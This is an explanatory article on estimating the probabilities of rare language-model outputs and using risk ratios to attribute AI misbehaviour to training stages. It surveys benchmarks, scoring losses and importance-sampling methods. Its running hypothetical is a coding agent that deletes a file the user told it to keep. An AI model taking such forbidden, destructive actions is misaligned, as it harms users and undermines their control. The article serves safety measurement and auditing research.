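# Estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs, and their use in attributing AI misbehavior

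## The two probabilities behind a risk ratio for AI misbehavior

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model produces a certain kind of output when that output is too rare to measure by running the model and counting. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) stated the problem formally for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Wu and Hilton were concerned with safety, because an output that almost never appears in ordinary use can become much more common when the inputs change, for instance when someone searches for inputs that trigger it.

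The same estimates can also help attribute misbehavior to its causes. After an AI system misbehaves, its developer, a regulator or a court may want to know whether a particular feature of the system, such as a stage of its training or a line in its instructions, was responsible. They cannot tell from the record of the incident alone, because a language model's output is partly random and the system might have done the same thing without that feature. But they can ask how much more often the misbehavior occurs with the feature than without it. The answer is a ratio of two probabilities, both of which may be very small for a well-trained system.

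### A model's output as a random draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

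A network computes its logits in many steps, and the numbers it produces along the way are its activations. In the small models that Wu and Hilton studied, the last set of activations is a list of 512 numbers, which a single matrix multiplication turns into logits for 48,262 tokens.

A program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The network computes new probabilities from the longer text, and these steps repeat until the program draws a token that marks the end. A model's whole output is therefore also a random draw. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. With an AI agent, some of the text consists of commands. Other software carries these out and feeds the results back to the model as more text, so the "output" is a whole course of action.

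Before applying the softmax, the program divides every logit by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one makes them less even. At temperature 0.5, the four probabilities in the example become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and at temperature 0.1 the top word's probability is 0.95. In the limit of temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt always gives the same text. Rare tokens change the most in relative terms. The word "that" has a probability of 0.08 at temperature 1, but about 4 in 100 million at temperature 0.1. A probability of misbehavior is therefore defined only for a given temperature, and attribution should use the temperature at which the system was running.

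Training sets the numbers in the network in stages. Jurafsky and Martin describe three: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text; instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of requests and good responses; and alignment, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. Each stage can shift the probability of any output, including outputs its designers weren't thinking about, so any stage can be suspected of causing misbehavior.

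### Factual and baseline probability

In a hypothetical case, a company's coding agent deletes a file that the user had told it to keep. Some of the company's engineers suspect that a late stage of the agent's training was the cause.

The misbehavior event is a yes-or-no property of a run: the agent deleted a file it had instructions to keep, or it did not. Deciding which requires a judge, meaning a classifier or a second model that reads the record of the run (and makes some errors of its own). The factual model is the agent as it was, late stage included, and the factual probability, p1, is the probability of the event in one run of it. The counterfactual model is the same agent without the late stage. Its probability of the event is the baseline probability, p0. Two summary figures follow:

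risk ratio = p1 / p0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 / p1

Let the true values be p1 = 2 in 10,000 and p0 = 4 in a million. The risk ratio is then 50 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.98, so the probability of a deletion would be 98% lower without the late stage. The engineers do not know any of these numbers and have to estimate them using two models that they can run.

Both figures come from epidemiology, where researchers compare how often a disease occurs in people with and without some exposure. Climate scientists adopted them in the early 2000s. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked whether anyone could ever sue over damage to the climate. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change credits Allen with the formula for the fraction.

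The first well-known application was to the European summer of 2003. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) asked how much human influence had raised the risk of such a heatwave. They argued that asking whether human activity caused it, in a simple deterministic sense, is ill-posed, because almost any such event might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate. They defined the event as a mean summer temperature more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average over a large part of the continent, a threshold crossed only in 2003 since 1851. They used a climate model to estimate the probability of crossing it with and without human influence, and concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. Their mean estimate of the fraction was 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in risk.

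Almost the same problem arises for AI systems, but it is easier in one respect. Climate scientists cannot observe an Earth without greenhouse gas emissions, so they depend on simplified simulations. A language model is a program, so researchers can run the model itself again. If the company kept a copy of its agent from just before the late stage, that copy is a reasonable candidate for the counterfactual model.

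*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) showed that, for a single incident, the fraction equals the probability that the cause was necessary, meaning that the event would not have happened without it, if two conditions hold. The first is that nothing that influences whether the cause is present also influences the event by another route. The second is that the cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have occurred. If only the first condition holds, the fraction is a lower bound on that probability. In the file-deletion case, the second condition fails if the late stage also stopped the agent from deleting some files that the earlier version would have deleted.

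A cause can be necessary without being sufficient. For the 2003 heatwave, Hannart and colleagues used illustrative values of p1 = 0.008 and p0 = 0.0008 per year, which give a probability of 0.9 that emissions were a necessary cause and only 0.0072 that they were a sufficient one. The invented agent is a more extreme case. If a deletion has happened, it very probably would not have happened without the late stage, but adding the late stage to a run that went well would produce a deletion only about twice in 10,000 times. Hannart and colleagues argue that necessity is what matters for assigning responsibility after the fact. They compare this to a civil lawsuit, where the threshold is a probability of one half, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.

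The ratio also depends heavily on how the event is defined. When Hannart and colleagues changed their event from a heatwave in 2003 to at least one such heatwave in 200 years, the probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation both came out at about 0.8. The change is larger for the agent. Over a million runs, at least one deletion is practically certain with the late stage and has a 98% probability without it. The risk ratio for "a deletion somewhere in a million runs" is therefore about 1.02 and the fraction about 0.02, although both models are unchanged. Because an incident happens in a particular run, p1 and p0 here are always probabilities per run.

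### Which query arrives, and which output follows

A run is random in two ways. Users send different queries, some of which are far more likely than others to lead to a deletion, and the model samples its output at random for any given query.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate the two by defining the elicitation probability of a query: the probability that one fixed query produces the event when the output is sampled. Write f1(o | x) for the probability that the factual model gives output o to query x, and f0(o | x) for the same under the counterfactual model. The elicitation probability of x under the factual model, e1(x), is the sum of f1(o | x) over all outputs o that count as the event. If D(x) is the probability that the next query is x, then

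p1 = sum over all queries x of D(x) · e1(x)

The probability per query is the average elicitation probability over the query distribution. The calculation for p0 is the same, with f0 in place of f1. Both probabilities must use the same query distribution. Otherwise the ratio mixes the effect of the training stage with the effect of a change in what users ask for.

The same average can come from very different distributions of risk across queries. A p1 of 2 in 10,000 could mean that every query has an elicitation probability of 0.0002, that one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.2 and the rest have none, or that one query in 5,000 produces a deletion every time. A developer would respond to each of these differently, and a sampling plan that works for one can fail for another. Suppose the engineers pick a single query at random and run it 10,000 times. In the first situation,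 they learn roughly as much as they would from running 10,000 different queries once each. In the second, they have a 999 in 1,000 chance of picking a query that never produces a deletion, and otherwise they see about 2,000 deletions.

Studies of rare outputs have examined different sources of chance. Wu and Hilton ran their models at temperature 0, so each input determined its output, every elicitation probability was 0 or 1, and only the input was random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the query fixed and estimated the probability of a harmful output to it. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, first taking the greedy output and then sampling 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy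 decoding and to 74.0% at least once in the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Many requests with a harmless greedy answer therefore have an elicitation probability above zero, though the average elicitation probability cannot be calculated from these percentages.

The two kinds of chance also behave differently as sources of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into a part that comes from which questions the tester happened to draw and a part that comes from which answers the model happened to give. If the tester draws n queries and samples K outputs for each, the variance of the estimated probability is

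(variance of e(x) across queries + average of e(x)·(1 − e(x)) / K) / n

Only the second term, the output term, shrinks as K grows, so resampling the same queries cannot replace drawing more of them. If one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.2, the output term makes up 80% of the variance at K = 1, and even unlimited resampling leaves a fifth of the variance. If one query in 5,000 always produces a deletion, resampling does not reduce the variance.

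*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both parts when comparing pairs of models on the same questions from standard ability tests, and found that the part due to sampled answers is typically larger. This is encouraging for ordinary testing but risky to assume for rare misbehavior, because Wang's tests have scores well above zero, whereas Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

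Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the output term, because this changes the behavior under study and can change the average. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test has an average score of 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0. A rare event can disappear entirely. If every query has an elicitation probability of 0.0002, and the agent's greedy output is always to keep the file, the measured probability at temperature 0 is zero.

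### Why counting fails

Naive sampling, the obvious way to estimate p1 and p0, draws queries from the distribution, runs the model once on each, and divides the number of events by the number of runs. The estimate is right on average and doesn't require knowing how the risk is spread across queries, but rare events take many runs to measure. Wu and Hilton note that once the probability falls well below one over the number of runs, the estimate is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

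Suppose the engineers run each version of their agent 10,000 times. They can expect 2 deletions from the factual model and 0.04 from the counterfactual one. About 96% of the time, the counterfactual model will produce no deletions, so the estimated risk ratio will have a zero in its denominator. About one time in seven, the factual model will produce none either. In the remaining 4% of cases, the estimate is still poor. A single deletion from the counterfactual model puts the estimate of p0 at 1 in 10,000, which is 25 times too high. With two deletions from the factual model, the estimated ratio is then 2 instead of 50.

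Observing zero events still gives some information about their probability. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that after n cases without a particular complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This is because, at a probability of 3/n, a run of n cases without an event would happen only about 5% of the time. For the counterfactual agent, zero deletions in 10,000 runs give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which is 75 times the true p0 and also higher than the true p1. So the engineers could not conclude from the zero that the late stage had made deletions more likely.

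Medical statisticians have several ways of dealing with a comparison group in which no events were observed. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists some of them, including reporting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, Bayesian methods, and a continuity correction, which adds a small constant to the counts. None of these methods makes up for the missing observations. For example, adding one half to each count, a common choice, turns 2 deletions against 0 into 2.5 against 0.5 and gives a ratio of 5. That ratio depends largely on the constant, and a smaller constant would have made it larger.

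More runs do solve the problem, but rarer events need more of them. For a small probability p, a relative standard error of δ takes about 1/(p·δ²) runs. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives this as the main drawback of the method. The precision depends on how many events the runs can be expected to contain, and a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 events.

| Relative standard error | Expected events | Runs for p1 (2 in 10,000) | Runs for p0 (4 in a million) |
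|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 10% | 100 | 500,000 | 25 million |

The baseline is the expensive side, by a factor equal to the risk ratio itself. The stronger the suspected cause, the more runs it takes to measure how rarely the event happens without it. (The error in the ratio combines the errors of both estimates, so it is larger than either.)

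The feasibility of 25 million runs depends on what each run involves. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values by running each of their models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight input distributions. This was feasible because the models had at most four layers and each run produced a single token. An agent's run, by contrast, can involve many steps of reading, writing and executing code. At an assumed ten cents a run, the baseline alone would cost $2.5 million, and each additional possible cause, such as a system prompt or an earlier training stage, needs its own counterfactual model and baseline.

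Climate scientists faced the same obstacle much earlier. Hannart and colleagues put the usual number of simulations at 10 to 100, for events that may occur once in a thousand years. Researchers could get around this because a heatwave is a temperature above a threshold. Every simulated summer has a temperature, even a mild one, so a researcher can fit a distribution to the upper tail of these values and estimate the probability of a summer hotter than any in the simulations. The log of an agent's run, by contrast, records only whether the file is gone. The model's activations, its logits, and the probabilities it assigns to outputs it did not produce could serve the same purpose as the temperature.

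## How an estimate of a rare probability is tested

A method that works from activations, logits or output probabilities instead of counts will always produce an estimate. Researchers check the estimate against a reference probability, which normally comes from naive sampling with far more compute. They can therefore test a method only on events whose probability has already been measured. For rarer events, they have to assume that the method is still as accurate.

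### The Wu and Hilton benchmark

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark that later work has reused. Its three models are small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The event occurs when the model's next token after the input, at temperature 0, is a particular target token. Detecting it requires no judge, because a program can check whether the target has the highest logit.

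The inputs come from eight distributions, each a recipe for a random string of 21 to 34 tokens:

- hexadecimal characters
- capitalized words from Python code, run together
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words
- letters paired with words that begin with them, as in "A for American R for Return"

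Except in the fixed parts, a program draws each token independently, so most of the strings are nonsense. The advantage is that the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The reference probabilities come from the 4.3 billion (2³²) runs for each combination of model and distribution. For each of the 24 combinations, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of the combinations, both with hexadecimal inputs, had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so the benchmark has 5,926 targets in all.

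Each method can use roughly 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this number so that a method could not succeed just by counting how often a token appears. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ has less than a 1% chance of appearing in that many runs, although one at the top of the range, 10⁻⁵, has about a 50% chance. But a method that could recombine its samples in pairs would have 4.3 billion pairs, enough to reach probabilities of 10⁻⁹. The number of model calls is only a rough measure of computation, since some methods also compute gradients and others reuse the same runs for every target.

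To avoid tailoring their methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on four of the distributions and finalized them before trying the other four. The results were similar on both halves. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the events are unrealistic, because a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and the behaviors that matter involve long outputs or actions in the world. The file-deleting agent differs from the benchmark in that its users write coherent requests, its output is long and random, and a judge has to decide what happened.

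### Scoring one estimate

Let p be the reference probability and q the estimate. The squared error, (p − q)², doesn't work for rare events. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times too high, but its squared error is about 10⁻¹². An estimate that is off by 10% when the true probability is 10⁻⁵ has the same squared error.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

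loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of p to q, so a given relative error produces the same loss at any rarity. An underestimate produces a larger loss than an overestimate by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or about 11 times too high.

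The best method on each model had an average loss between 1.4 and 1.7, compared with 2.5 to 2.6, depending on the model, for giving the best possible constant answer for every target. An average loss is harder to translate into a typical error than a single loss is, because an average of 1.5 could mean that one estimate in 63 is a hundred times too low and all the others are perfect.

Wu and Hilton also wanted a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an investigator thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. The investigator's overall probability for the event is the average of the two, about 5 in a million, and this estimate also has the lowest expected Itakura–Saito loss. The estimate with the lowest expected squared log error is 10⁻⁷, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 50 times lower.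 The choice between the two losses made little difference to Wu and Hilton's comparison of methods.

### Estimates of zero

If a method finds no instance of the event, its estimate may be exactly zero, which makes p/q infinite. Zero estimates were common, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. The first term shifts and stretches the estimates on a logarithmic scale, and b turns zeros into a small positive number. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. When scoring a target, they fitted these values to the other targets only, so that the target's own true probability could not improve its score.

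Even so, the fit requires the true answers for those other targets, and it can hide large errors. If a method's estimates were all ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 would give it a perfect score. Naive sampling returns almost all zeros, so the fit turns its estimates into a constant, which is why Wu and Hilton use the best constant's score for it. The corrected losses therefore measure how well a method would do after calibration on a couple of hundred similar events with known probabilities. The engineers investigating a file deletion have only one event and no similar events with known probabilities to calibrate on.

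Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, raise this objection and propose a loss that scores the raw estimates. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss adds up a cost along the path from the true probability to the estimate:

loss = ∫ from p to q of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

Each point t on the path contributes its distance from the truth, divided by a power of t, so points near zero get the most weight. The small constant ε keeps the division finite at t = 0, so an estimate of zero has a finite loss. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. When ε = 0, the loss penalizes both equally at α = 1.5 and equals the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2.

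When averaging over many targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that the same relative error counts about equally however rare the event is. A third setting, γ, can give rarer events more weight, so that an event ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much. They suggest different settings for different uses. The last column below follows from their formula with ε set to zero.

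| Use | α | γ | Cost of a tenfold underestimate relative to a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Product safety oversight | 1.7–2.2 | 0 | 2 to 9 |
| Stress tests of the rarest events | 1.5–2.5 | 0.5–1 | 1 to 22 |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 3–6 | 1–2 | 100 to 350,000 |

These standards differ greatly, and the choice between them can change which method ranks best. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe may reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates. For attribution, there is no obvious reason to prefer either error, since overestimating p0 understates the effect of the suspected cause and underestimating p0 exaggerates it.

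The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of ε. The loss can therefore show that a method returning many zeros is bad, but it can't reliably measure how bad. At α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used (3.5 × 10⁻¹²), an estimate of zero for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 334, as much as 113 tenfold errors combined. With an ε ten times larger, the loss would be about 103. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the scores of the methods that often return zero changed sharply, while their main comparisons between the other methods held over almost the whole range.

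### Errors across repeated runs

The benchmark scores one estimate for each of many targets. An investigator has a single target and needs to know how far off an estimate might be by chance. Measuring this requires repeating the whole estimate many times on the same target.

The usual summary of such repetitions is the average squared relative error, (q/p − 1)². Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, argue that this average is misleading for rare events. The squared error of an underestimate is at most 1, even when the estimate is zero, whereas estimates 10 and 100 times too high have squared errors of 81 and 9,801. The average can therefore depend almost entirely on a few huge overestimates, which a tester may never see.

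A test with too few runs can make a poor method look good. Suppose a method returns a tenth of the true probability in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 900 times the true probability in the remaining one. Its estimates are right on average, but its average squared relative error is about 809. A tester who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of missing the large value and would then report an average squared relative error of 0.81, which is better than the 1 that always answering zero would score. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their data. The event with the worst estimates, which were widely scattered and mostly too low, also showed the largest improvement over naive sampling by this measure.

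They use the quantile log error instead. For each repetition they compute the log error, which is the distance between estimate and reference in powers of ten, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. They then report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the reference. The invented method above has a quantile log error of 1, which fairly describes what someone running it once would get. The drawback is that the worst 5% of runs can be arbitrarily bad without affecting the figure.

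| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-Power Bregman loss (α = 1.5, weighted, ε = 0) | Squared relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 | 81 | 1 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 | 9,801 | 2 |

The quantile log error can also be used to state how many runs an estimate needs. For an event of probability p, naive sampling reaches a value of 1 after about 3/p runs, when the event has a 95% chance of having occurred at least once. The file-deleting agent's baseline probability is 4 in a million, so this takes about 750,000 runs, compared with 25 million for a relative standard error of 10%.

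### How far the references reach

All of these scores compare a method's estimate with a reference that is usually an estimate too. Parulekar and Liu calculated the error in the benchmark's references. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences, so the relative standard error is 48%. It falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and about 5% at 10⁻⁷. About 22% of the targets have references based on fewer than 20 occurrences, so even a perfect method would appear to make errors on them. This noise is small compared with the methods' errors, which are often a factor of ten or more, but it matters when two methods perform similarly. Some comparisons between methods changed when Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest occurrences.

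References for larger models are much weaker. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates of harmful outputs against counts from 10,000 samples per query, so the smallest nonzero probability they could measure was 10⁻⁴. If a method correctly estimates a probability of 10⁻⁷ for some query, the 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no harmful output, which rules out only probabilities above about 3 in 10,000. The count can expose a large overestimate, but it can't confirm an estimate that small. Yang and colleagues calculated that measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by counting would take about 10¹¹ runs.

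Yang and colleagues found a reference that takes much less computation when the event is that a given token appears anywhere in the output to a fixed prompt. In each run, they add up the probability that the model gives the token at each step, stopping if it appears, instead of just recording whether it appears. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability of the event. Every run contributes something, even if the token never appears, and the same runs can be used for every token in the vocabulary. With 1,024,000 runs, they measured a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with a relative standard error of 0.74%. For a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ in Gemma-2, a larger model from Google, the error was 1.32%.

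The shortcut works only when the event is defined by which tokens appear. When Yang and colleagues defined an event by a profanity classifier's score, they had to go back to counting, and with 512,000 runs their estimates of probabilities near 10⁻⁴ still had errors of 15% and 18%. A deleted file is more like the profanity score. The model never computes a probability that the judge will decide the agent deleted a protected file, so there is no such probability to add up at each step.

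The engineers can test a method on related events that are common enough to count. Wu and Hilton tuned some of their methods this way on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and Parulekar and Liu did the same. The engineers might use cases in which the agent edits a protected file without deleting it. But good results on edits would not guarantee good results on deletions, even if the two events were alike in everything but rarity. Parulekar and Liu found that one method's overestimates grew as the events became rarer.

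## Importance sampling over inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution under which the event is common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution. Wu and Hilton built two such methods, which scored best on their benchmark.

### The importance sampling identity

As before, D(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution, and e(x) is its elicitation probability (always 0 or 1 in the benchmark). Let g(x) be the probability of x under the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

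p = sum over x of D(x) · e(x) = sum over x of g(x) · [D(x) / g(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from g. To estimate p, a program draws n inputs from g, runs the model on each, adds up the importance weights D(x)/g(x) of the inputs that triggered the event, and divides the total by n. The estimate is right on average as long as g gives nonzero probability to every input that can trigger the event.

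Suppose the event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a proposal makes every triggering input 100,000 times more likely, so that the event occurs in 10% of samples. Each triggering input then has a weight of 10⁻⁵. A thousand samples contain about 100 events, so the estimate is about 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is correct. The number of events has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative standard error is about 9.5%. Naive sampling would need about 110 million samples to be as precise.

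A perfect proposal would draw only triggering inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and one sample would be enough, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p. Real proposals make some triggering inputs much more likely but rarely produce others. For example, half of the 10⁻⁶ might come from requests to tidy a folder and half from requests to rename files, and the proposal could produce a triggering tidying request in 10% of samples but a triggering renaming request in only one sample in 100,000. A thousand samples then have a 99% chance of containing no triggering renaming request, in which case the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 1% of cases, a single such request, with a weight of 0.05, makes the estimate about 50 times too high.

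Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and it is hard to detect from the sample itself. In the 99% case, the engineers see about 100 events with identical weights and calculate a standard error of about 9.5%, just as they would with a good proposal. If the proposal undersampled most of the ways the event can happen, instead of half of them, the estimate could be far too low and look equally precise.

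### Changing the probabilities of single tokens

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds a proposal by changing how likely each token is at each position of the input. It uses gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if its input changed slightly.

The network receives each input token as a list of 48,262 numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. Let M(x) be the logit of the target token after input x. The gradient of M(x) with respect to these numbers has one entry for every possible token at every position. The difference between two entries at the same position estimates how much the target's logit would change if one token replaced the other. This estimate is a linear approximation because it treats the effect of a full replacement as a scaled-up version of the effect of a tiny change.

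ITGIS averages these gradients over many inputs to get a score for each token v at each position i, and then raises the probabilities of tokens with high scores:

s_i(v) = average over inputs x drawn from g of the gradient entry for token v at position i

g_i(v) = D_i(v) · exp(s_i(v) / T) / Z_i

Here D_i(v) is the token's original probability at that position, and Z_i is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. T is a temperature, unrelated to the one used for sampling outputs. If one token scores 3 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 20 at T = 1 and 2.7 at T = 3. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the same work, which Wu and Hilton did there, explains the exponential form in a footnote. For given scores, this form maximizes the average score minus T times the KL divergence,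 a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved from the original. A larger T therefore penalizes moving away from the original distribution more heavily.

The scores and the proposal g depend on each other, so ITGIS computes them iteratively. It draws inputs, computes their gradients, updates the scores and g, and draws again from the new g.

Every position remains independent of the others, so the weight of an input is easy to calculate exactly:

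D(x) / g(x) = product over positions i of Z_i · exp(−s_i(x_i) / T)

Small changes to the token probabilities at each position multiply across the input. If a proposal doubles the probability of one token at each of 30 positions, the string made of those 30 tokens becomes about a billion times more likely. This is how ITGIS can sample events with probabilities near 10⁻⁹ without changing the token distribution at any single position very much.

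### Walking through whole inputs

Sampling each token independently is also the weakness of ITGIS. ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. If all tokens are equally likely initially, no token is better than any other on average, so the averaged gradients do not favor any token. An independent proposal could still make matches common by choosing one token almost every time in both positions, but it would then almost never draw matches of other tokens, which is under-coverage again.

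Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead, using the target's actual logit:

g(x) = D(x) · exp(M(x) / T) / Z

Under this proposal, every matching pair becomes more likely. The difficulty is drawing from it, because Z is a sum over every possible input. MHIS uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution whose constant is unknown. The algorithm takes a random walk through the inputs, and in the long run visits each input in proportion to g(x):

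1. Draw a starting input x from the original distribution.
2. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient of the target's logit there.
3. Draw a replacement token for that position, with higher probabilities for tokens that the gradient favors. This gives a candidate input x′.
4. Run the model on x′ and compute r = [g(x′) · φ(x | x′)] / [g(x) · φ(x′ | x)], where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x.
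5. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Return to step 2, recording at each step whether the current input triggers the event.

Z appears in both the numerator and denominator of r, so it cancels. The φ terms correct for the gradient's influence on which candidates are proposed. If these terms and the original probabilities balance and T = 1, a replacement that lowers the target's logit by 2 has a 14% chance of being accepted. The walk can therefore leave an input with a high target logit and find different ones.

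The weight for an input visited by the walk follows from the definition of g:

D(x) / g(x) = Z · exp(−M(x) / T)

Inputs with high target logits are overrepresented in the walk, so they must get smaller weights. The last line of the pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's appendix has the inverse of the correct weight, which would give these inputs larger weights, so an implementation of MHIS based on the appendix needs to correct it. The weight depends on Z. Z is the average of exp(M(x)/T) under the original distribution, so it can be estimated from ordinary random inputs. If Z is off by some factor, the final estimate is off by the same factor.

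MHIS has drawbacks that ITGIS avoids. Successive inputs differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent samples. Each step also requires running the model and computing a gradient. Parulekar and Liu measured a median of 132 seconds per target for MHIS on the two-layer model, compared with 72 for ITGIS.

### Accuracy on the benchmark

Wu and Hilton's average Itakura–Saito losses, after the fit that replaces zeros, were as follows (lower is better):

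| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.37 | 1.55 | 2.49 |
| 2 layers | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.59 |
| 4 layers | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.62 |

Both methods beat the best constant on every model, though by less than one might hope, given that they search for the event directly. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which are easier to interpret. For MHIS on the four-layer model, the average squared error was 2.81 in natural logarithms. Its square root is 1.68, and e^1.68 is about 5.3, so a typical estimate was off by a factor of about five. By comparison, always guessing 10⁻⁷ would typically be off by a factor of 14 if the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the benchmark's range.

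ITGIS gets worse as the models get larger, while MHIS does not. ARC attributes this to larger models being less like linear functions and responding more to combinations of tokens. Both methods use gradients, but a misleading gradient does more harm to ITGIS because it produces a bad proposal distribution. In MHIS, it produces bad candidates, which the walk usually rejects after the model computes their actual logits. The trend is suggestive at best, since it comes from only three models, none with more than four layers.

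### When the search finds nothing

If none of the sampled inputs triggers the event, there are no weights to add up and the estimate is exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu found that this happened often with both methods on the benchmark's rarest targets.

Finding no events with importance sampling is also less informative than finding none with naive sampling, which puts an upper limit on the event's probability. If 10,000 samples from a proposal contain no deletion, the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies to the probability of a deletion under the proposal. It limits the probability under the original distribution only if the engineers know how much the proposal might have undersampled inputs that lead to deletions, and usually they don't. For attribution, this problem is greatest with the counterfactual model, because the event is rarer there.

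The fit in Wu and Hilton's scoring hides much of this problem. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with their own loss, at the setting that treats over- and underestimates alike:

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 225 | 456 |
| 2 layers | 443 | 453 |
| 4 layers | 707 | 380 |

The same pattern appears, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. But two methods that work from activations, and so don't need to find a triggering input, had average losses between 17 and 67. One of them, a method from Wu and Hilton, had scored worse than both ITGIS and MHIS after the fit. This reversed ranking is more relevant to an investigator, who would have only the raw estimates. The size of the gap is less informative because it depends on the choice of ε. Still, at the same ε, a method that always estimated zero would score about 720 on targets spread evenly on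 a logarithmic scale, and ITGIS on the four-layer model was hardly better than that.

The results also varied widely with the kind of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a raw loss of 39 for letters paired with words but 1,167 for capitalized words from Python code. A search that works well for one kind of input may therefore not work for another.

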